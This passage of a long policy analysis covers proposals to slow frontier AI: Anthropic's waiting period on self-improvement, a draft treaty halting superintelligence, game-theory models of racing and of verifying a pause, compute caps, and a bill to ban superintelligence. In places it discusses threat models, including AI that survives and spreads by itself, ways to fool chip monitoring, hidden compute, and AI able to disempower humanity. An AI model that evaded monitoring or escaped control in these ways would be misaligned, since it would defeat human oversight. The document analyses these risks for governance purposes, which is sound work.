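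Under his proposal, which falls between the extremes, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

If each generation of models took 120 days to produce the next, a 14-day wait would make the cycle 12% longer, and a 75-day wait would make it 63% longer. If AI then cut the work to 30 days, the same waits would lengthen the cycle by 47% and 250%. A wait has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest, because the cycle can't be shorter than the wait, however quickly the machines work. This is a simplification, since researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. A company could also avoid the rule by making many small improvements,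 none of them "significant" by itself.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are joining them. The company found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

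### How much time this buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following median delays.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
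| 60 to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

In the model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these estimates are uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait would apply to every small improvement in an AI model.

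Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That can be true even if Lifland is right, because a company can lose six weeks of its commercial lead without delaying dangerous AI by nearly as much. Anthropic's smaller-scale research has continued, so its researchers may know how to train a better model by January than they could have in November. The delay could still make the next model safer by giving the company time to protect it from theft and align it better, but it gives the rest of the world very little extra time.

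Recent progress makes the delay look even smaller. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. On November 5, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guessed perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

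From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress about 1.7-fold, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range, which would mean that AI is a useful research tool, and 2.4 at the top, which would mean that the feedback is already powerful.

At twice the old pace, Anthropic would make two years' worth of old-pace progress every year, one year more than before. Even if it had stopped all work for six weeks, it would have lost only 12 weeks of that progress, less than a quarter of the yearly gain.

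METR's finding has other limits. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone, and it considered the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measure also leaves out work that is hard to specify. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic's products got worse at following instructions during the same period. This is one customer's experience, but better test scores don't always mean a more useful model.

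Still, the report changed some forecasts. Lifland and colleagues now all think AI will probably reach the level of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down. This is the level at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. In August, the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance before 2029. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50%, and reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reacted by calling for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

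### Who can check, and who writes the rules

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it actually starts. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough, and which research is exempt from the 14-day wait as safety work. As the post points out, Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

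Some outside evidence suggests that the delay is real. A securities filing on October 26, a month before the essay, said that Anthropic had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement in such a filing could have legal consequences. It is less clear that the delay hurt the company. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

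Amodei's answer is an embedded evaluator who could see training schedules and check which jobs had used a new model. METR's report shows that such access can produce findings that outsiders could not have reached, but also how a company can keep the most important evidence private. To make the 14-day wait credible, Anthropic could let METR state publicly each year whether the company had kept to it, without revealing anything about the research.

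The other worry is that established companies will write rules that keep new ones out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, who says that only developers with armies of lawyers could comply, and that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. Testing, audits and evaluators have fixed costs that a rich company can bear more easily than a new one. But the law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would not cover most startups. The waiting period would favor challengers, since a company whose models were well behind could keep working while the leaders waited.

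A better reason for suspicion is a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress, which Politico reported on in October. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden some state rules, including, critics said, parts of a California law that Anthropic had endorsed in 2025. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic official said the company would revise the language on state laws. Part 2 says a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and states should be free to go further in most areas.

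Anthropic may have improved its position after criticism, or it may be telling the public and lawmakers different things. The text of the next bill it supports should show which is true. The bill would fit the essay if it contained the waiting period, the power to block internal training and the freedom for states, but not if it were another version of the October draft.

Even a law written in good faith would depend on judgments that nobody can yet make well. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company could not get around. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block dangerous models, but expects constant disputes over which models are dangerous because the science of risk assessment is so poor. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors could measure computing power more easily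 than safety, but a cap would also slow harmless research.

### A pause that everyone joined

Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Only the first reason depends on what other countries do, so Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if all the relevant parties joined it, a question he credits to the writer Scott Alexander. If the answer is yes, Amodei disagrees with those who want a halt mostly about whether an agreement could hold, and both sides should be working on verification. If the answer is no, rivalry with China is not his decisive objection, and his case against a pause rests on his belief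 that people can build AI safely. Mowshowitz suspects that the answer is no, and says Amodei does not explain why he holds that belief or how he would discover that he was wrong.

Amodei's essays suggest part of a reply. He is open to slowing down with China, since his third step is to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Singh reports that a limit on recursive self-improvement might be part of such talks. But Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For someone who expects such benefits, an indefinite pause would mean the deaths of many people AI could have saved, even if everybody joined it, so only a large reduction in risk would justify it. Lifland expects a large reduction, because the group doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence.

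Slowing down for long without China would be hard, by Amodei's own figures. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, but says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If they used their entire lead for safety, they would usually gain between a quarter and all of the time he wants, and would have no lead left. Amodei would extend the lead with tighter controls on chips, and Mowshowitz thinks it is already longer than Amodei suggests. Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiating. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

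### Handing decisions to AI

On November 25, 2026, Axios reported that executives at other companies were pushing back against a view it described as common inside Anthropic. Its unnamed sources said the view was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Slowing down doesn't solve the problem this raises, because people could lose control of their future even to an AI that worked exactly as its builders intended.

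*Being Against Handoverism*, by Mowshowitz, quotes in full a reply in which Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argued, people should not give up governing themselves for efficiency or security, and he thinks the same applies to government by AI. He distinguished governing from doing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also considers building the next generation of AI a task, but he wants limits on it because AI might improve faster than people could control it.

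Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements. The closest thing to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation that someone other than Amodei appears to have given. Axios had written that the rival executives were criticizing what some people see as Amodei's worldview. Amodei denied holding that view, but his denial does not establish how common it is among his employees. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also rejected the idea of handing over control.

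Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang supported keeping humans in charge. On the day Amodei published Part 2, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contains no numerical limit, timetable or means of enforcement.

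Agreement among the executives may matter less than competition between their companies. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name roon observes that organizations come to speed up AGI and give more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outcompete one that waits for a manager to decide, and an army may face the same pressure. Amodei's argument about China increases the danger. If democracies must keep up with autocracies in building AI, their generals may conclude that they must also keep up in obeying it. He could answer that a democracy builds AI to protect its self-government and would defeat that purpose by handing the government to a machine. That is a good reason to refuse, but the generals would still face pressure to keep up with their rivals.

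Mowshowitz thinks that the known alternatives to a handover are either worse or unstable once superintelligence exists, and concludes that the only good plan is not to build it. Among the executives, Wang came closest to that position when he questioned in a November post whether superintelligence is inevitable. He had already shown doubts about racing in 2025, when he co-wrote the proposal to deter a race to superintelligence with the threat of sabotage. But Wang also runs Meta's AI development, and what the company trains next will be better evidence than his posts of how seriously he takes those doubts.

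## A proposed international agreement to halt superintelligence

Dario Amodei's first reason for not stopping AI development is that authoritarian countries would carry on. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a plan for stopping every country at once, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It sets out a treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Under the treaty, the United States and China would halt their own work toward superintelligence and lead a coalition to stop everyone else's, possibly for decades.

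Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign their proposed treaty. They think AI developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a treaty. Governments already take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely, they point out.

### What the draft would prohibit

The draft measures the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, and sets several compute thresholds.

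| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Over 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as many operations to train as the treaty's upper limit would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they set the limit below the level they expect to be dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

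Countries would also have to register their chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so people with smaller clusters could experiment but would find it very hard to train a prohibited model.

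Finding the chips would be the hard part. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate a data center with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect great difficulty below 100. The draft gives states 120 days to gather every covered cluster, but according to its appendix, finding the smallest ones would take about two years. Smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A hundred hidden chips could reach the prohibited amount of training compute in 117 days. The limit leaves a margin for error, so this alone would not be a disaster, and a training run a hundred times larger would take the same chips 32 years.

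New chips are easier to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, and states outside the agreement would generally be unable to buy chips or the equipment to make them. At the facilities, inspectors might use tamper-proof cameras, power readings, and network cables that are fast enough to run a finished model but too slow to train a large one. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

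### Why it restricts research

The draft also prohibits some AI research. Scher and colleagues concede that such bans are normally a bad idea, but they include this one because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given capability. On the estimate they use, the requirement falls threefold every year, or by a factor of 243 in five years. A capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then take about 4 × 10²¹, few enough that no one would need permission. Sixteen unregistered H100s could perform them in three days, rather than the two years needed today.

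Progress could also be faster than that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer, cut the computing needed about sevenfold. Other estimates put the yearly reduction as high as 60-fold, and at that rate the computing needed for the prohibited capability would fall below the permission threshold in less than 14 months. If researchers kept improving their methods, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

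The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. States could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited part of this research. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would stay legal.

To enforce the restrictions, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Whistleblowers and their families would be offered asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. A government would struggle to recruit many of them secretly. But a few people pursuing an entirely different approach on ordinary computers might escape notice, according to the draft's commentary. Restrictions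 on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge in the United States. A 1946 law made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even outside government, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that violates freedom of speech.

The plan is also out of date in one important respect. It lets existing models run with little supervision of their use, because in August 2025 they did not seem able to do much for AI research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that current models speed it up considerably. A treaty signed now would therefore have to check whether running models were doing prohibited research, which Scher and colleagues describe as much harder than detecting a new training run.

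### Would rival states join?

People who think a halt is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two states each choose whether to race or pause. If the other pauses, racing brings supremacy, and if the other races, racing at least avoids falling behind. Each state therefore races regardless of what it expects the other to do, even though both would prefer that both paused than that both raced.

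That conclusion depends on how bad a catastrophe would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which a catastrophe can be worse for a state than losing. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. They therefore have a stake in the result, but anyone can check the mathematics.

In the model, a state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything). In a catastrophe, both states lose C. A state that pauses takes full precautions but may still build superintelligence first. If it does, it causes no catastrophe, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing one.

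If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures technological uncertainty. Racing against a rival that has paused multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

In an illustrative example, two states are level (Δ = 0), the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely, so each expects a payoff of 0.50. If one races alone, its odds of winning rise about 4.5-fold, which raises its chance from 50% to 82%. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is only 0.08 if C is 5. The table gives one state's expected payoffs at three values of C.

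| C | Both pause | Race while the rival pauses | Pause while the rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The first row is the prisoner's dilemma. Once C exceeds about 1.6, neither state gains by breaking a joint pause, though each would still race if it expected the other to. Once C exceeds about 8.9, each state does best by pausing even if the other races.

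The result changes when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is between about 1 and 3.7, the leader does best to pause, but the laggard does best to race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. An agreement would then have to include a further incentive for the laggard to pause, or a threat against it if it races.

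A government that believed it had a 15% chance of destroying its own country would surely set C well above 1.6. In the model, then, this belief seems to matter more than the rivalry. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024. But these are weak evidence of what the two governments would do, and President Trump has since rejected a slowdown.

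Two of the model's assumptions also favor a pause. The first is that full precautions remove all danger, though nobody knows how to achieve this. The second is that a state that pauses alone has an 18% chance of winning against an equal rival that races. If that chance were zero, a joint pause would still be stable once C passed about 2.3, but pausing alone would never be worthwhile, however terrible the catastrophe. Each state would then need very good evidence that the other had stopped.

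Other countries would have to stop too. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone would gain perhaps a couple of years. They propose offering other countries security and access to chips for permitted uses, and putting economic pressure on those that refuse.

### Would they keep it?

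Detecting cheating is useful only if the other side still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) turned this into a test for a case where two countries have paused and the one that is behind secretly starts again. The time needed to detect the cheating, plus the time the leader needs to restart its program, must be shorter than the time the cheater needs to catch up.

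In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less left to copy as it gets closer. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later would catch up faster. It could catch up in 8.6 months if it started a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it started two years in. An inspection system that took ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the two countries had not changed.

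Gan then asks how much inspection the countries would pay for. In the example, a country gets 2.5 from mutual cooperation, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race. Deterrence requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheating country in time, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than cooperating. At first, inspectors can take 31 months on average to detect cheating and still deter it.

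| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Slowest average detection that still deters | Would both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 31 months | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | No |

At the assumed prices, neither country will pay to detect violations in less than 18 months on average, because faster detection would cost more than cooperation is worth. Voluntary cooperation can therefore last only until month 18.9. If inspections cost twice as much, it can't start at all. These values are invented, so the exact date means little, but how the deadline changes with the assumptions is informative.

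With this level of deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. That might be tolerable in a trade agreement, but hardly in one on superintelligence. Keeping the chance below 10%, even at the start of the pause, would take about three and a half times as much inspection as either country would pay for in the example.

Gan also finds that the deadline comes sooner when the rivals are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Two such countries could not begin an agreement at the assumed cost of inspection, but they could if that cost were halved. Chinese developers are probably only months behind American ones, so it matters a great deal how much they depend on American advances and how many chips they have.

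The threat to resume racing must also be believable. If a race is likely enough to end in catastrophe, a leader that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused, and a cheat who foresees this has little to fear. When Gan assumes an 80% risk of catastrophe from racing, the threat is not credible for the first six months, until safety research has lowered that risk. Fear of catastrophe encourages states to pause in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but in Gan's model too much of it makes the pause harder to enforce. The draft treaty deals with this partly by letting states sabotage or attack a cheat's data centers, so that they can respond without racing.

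Gan applies the test to Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centers, and research would be transparent.

If the pause began in January 2035 and Gan's illustrative numbers held, voluntary cooperation would become unsustainable in July 2036, more than three years before the planned restart. If both countries also committed to the same verified safety research, cooperation would be worth more to them and could last until early 2037. Halving the cost of inspection would make cooperation last roughly three years. Neither change alone would sustain it for the full five years.

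The best remedy may be to slow the growth of computing power, which would multiply about a thousandfold during Plan A's pause at the rate Gan assumes. The draft treaty lets its governing council cap the yearly production of AI chips. If total computing power stopped growing, the time needed to catch up would stop shrinking. Stopping that growth would be very expensive for chipmakers and their customers. The draft does not require states to do safety research, and adding such a commitment would be much cheaper.

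Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive, perhaps because the cheater can use its advantage immediately. If all that matters is who reaches the next major milestone first, the leader in this example could restart on schedule and still win, so cheating would achieve much less.

### How long the option lasts

A treaty that could work now might be impossible in five years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to undo. Barnett also helped write the draft treaty and wants governments to act early, so the list is partly an argument for his own plan.

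| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new approaches that need far less computing; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive and spread by itself |
| Difficult | Untraceable existing chips; untraceable chip production; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China |
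| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; refusal to admit inspectors; unwillingness to punish violators |

Creating a dangerous model may be the most important of these steps. Training a leading model takes perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running one takes only a few. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a consumer hard drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines, and no developer can prove to a rival government that it has deleted all of them. Governments would therefore have to monitor even small groups of chips.

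Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe directly or substantially help to develop another model that can. Whether today's models meet the second test is debatable. At Anthropic they still mostly assist researchers, but the trend is toward AI doing the work by itself. Barnett warns that the world may pass a point of no return without a clear sign, since nobody knows how many hidden chips are too many or can predict before training what a model will be able to do.

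Whether superintelligence can be stopped may therefore change over time. Someone who called it unstoppable in 2026 could be wrong that year and right by 2031, partly because governments had believed the claim and failed to act while they could. Stopping it could also become easier in some respects, since companies can lose political influence and a frightening accident could persuade states to accept inspectors they had refused. But neither change would undo the spread of a secret or of a model that thousands of people had copied.

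Barnett recommends several steps that would preserve the option of a halt without imposing one yet. Governments would track chips, build location checks into new ones, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing and exchange information about AI with rivals. These precautions are sensible, but they would also affect who holds power. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing from large data centers instead. That would help inspectors but make small firms and universities more dependent on the biggest cloud companies, even if no halt ever followed.

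### Could the enforcers become tyrants?

The most serious objection to a worldwide halt is that whoever enforces it might be impossible to remove from power. In 2025 lectures, the investor Peter Thiel warned that fear of technological catastrophe could lead people to accept a tyrannical world government. Bostrom's 2019 paper The Vulnerable World Hypothesis suggests that if some invention made it easy for a few people to devastate civilization, preventing that might require extremely thorough surveillance and strong global governance. Bostrom acknowledged that both could be abused.

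Unlike a tyranny in one country, a worldwide authority would have no rivals to put pressure on it, and its people would have nowhere to flee. If it could also decide which research was too dangerous, it might classify tools that helped its opponents as dangerous. It could then keep temporary emergency powers forever, because it would decide when the emergency had ended.

The draft treaty would create a technical body, not a world government. The body would have inspectors but no army, and would rely on states for most of its intelligence. An Executive Council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, would appoint the body's director and could overrule it. The Council would act only by consensus, so neither country could use it to make new rules against the other's will. Scher and colleagues thus give a veto to each of the two countries they most need to sign, whereas Baruch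 wanted to abolish the veto in atomic matters.

A state that suspects a secret site can request a special inspection, and the accused country must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The draft relies on each country's spies, routine inspections and whistleblowers to make up for this. It also lets any member with credible evidence of a violation act alone against the offender through sabotage, seizure or military strikes, usually after trying sanctions and diplomacy. That member must explain its action publicly, stop once the danger has passed, and not use the action to seize territory or change a government. The Council reviews such actions afterwards, but since it needs consensus, either of its two founders could presumably block a finding against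 itself.

Other countries have much less protection. A French laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would normally need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. France could recommend changes to the treaty, but the Council could ignore them, and its own amendments would bind France without its consent. A country may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Countries that left or never joined could still be attacked if they tried to build superintelligence. This power to attack is broader than it first appears, because the draft treats any unauthorized training run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose.

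The greater danger of tyranny is therefore that two powerful governments would agree to keep everyone else down, rather than that one world ruler would emerge. Their rivalry would protect each from the other, but not smaller countries or their own citizens. A government that has to track AI researchers and their jobs could use the same records against dissidents. Scher and colleagues propose narrow legal powers, transparency and international oversight to prevent such abuse, but leave most of the details to later negotiations.

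Their main reply is that continuing would be worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its builders could control it. For someone who expects neither, the agreement would impose real limits on freedom to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The objection about surveillance is also, in one respect, a reason to act early. If dangerous training ever became possible on home computers, inspectors would have to watch people rather than just the large data centers it needs now. Restrictions on research are meant to prevent that, though they also require the authorities to watch researchers.

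The draft is weakest on how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as years of proven success in alignment research, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. None of these conditions appears in the draft's fifteen articles, and the treaty has no end date. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Council could change the rules. Either founding member could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely, even if every other country thought the conditions had been met. Negotiators could write the conditions into the treaty and give the other members a vote on whether they had been met.

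### Narrower caps on computing

A halt could also intrude less on research and rely less on a central authority. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computing used to train an AI system and on the rate at which it can run. China and the United States would each have to decide independently not to build superintelligence, then make a verifiable agreement. Countries could enforce the caps under their own laws, without a global police force.

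Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of clusters. It could also stop working after a set number of operations unless it received a new license. Several authorities might have to approve each license, so that no single one could keep the chips running on its own. Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its replies to a signal, since nothing travels faster than light. The chips would report how much computing they did without revealing the data or the model.

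Aguirre's limit on running speed fills a gap in the draft treaty, which largely allows existing models to keep running. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and in some cases hold executives criminally responsible. Companies could reduce their liability by building systems that lack one of those three traits. This would allow more useful AI than a general halt would.

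But Aguirre does not propose to restrict research on better training methods, so the caps would become less effective as those methods improved. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for the same performance fell 2.5-fold a year, or about 98-fold in five years. If the most capable AI followed the same trend, he concedes, a cap would not be useful for long. Governments could keep lowering it, but it would then apply to a growing number of ordinary computers, and the plan would gradually lose its main advantage over the draft treaty.

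## Bills to ban superintelligence and voluntary agreements with the companies

On October 22, 2025, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement they signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. It also requires "strong public buy-in".

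More than 71,000 people have now signed the open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope. People can oppose companies trying to build superintelligence without believing it is near. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, signed even though he distrusts long-range predictions about AI.

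The condition about public buy-in goes further than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, whose suggested conditions for ending a halt all concern safety and control. Under the statement, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it, for instance because they didn't want machines to take over most valuable work. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the institute, said that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK." But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree or how to determine whether it has.

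Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, said the proposal simply demanded adequate safety measures and was not a ban "in the usual sense". That is fair if researchers can eventually meet the first condition, but the prohibition would be permanent if nobody ever learns to control superintelligence.

### What a poll can show about consent

The institute published a poll of Americans along with the statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, because the 95% are everyone who did not support unregulated development, and they could include people with no opinion and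 people who want the United States to race under some regulation.

The 64% is better evidence, but the pollster didn't mention any drawbacks to waiting. Some respondents might have answered differently if told that waiting could delay medical treatments, or that China might carry on. Others might have become more cautious on hearing that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%, as Common Dreams reports. The poll also covered only one country, though superintelligence would affect all of them.

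Even so, a poll can show a lack of public consent more easily than it can show consent. If most people oppose a project when asked a simple question, its builders can hardly claim public support. But a narrow majority in favor, on a question most people had never thought about, would be a poor basis for doing something irreversible. Italians decided on nuclear power by referendum after months of public argument, which is closer to what "strong public buy-in" should mean.

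In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he seemed unaware that the term already had a meaning. If his usage spreads, many people who answer poll questions about superintelligence will be thinking of chatbots.

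### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department writes safety rules. Unlike the statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting the ban. Congress could still repeal it, so in practice the public would consent through a vote in both houses.

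Sanders and Casar changed how they described superintelligence. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That would cover AGI and arguably some models already on sale. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprints in *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". This is closer to the usual meaning, but it doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert in each field.

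A system also meets the definition if it is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, even if it isn't better than people at most things. This test avoids arguments about what intelligence is because it concerns the danger itself, but nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle whether a system meets it.

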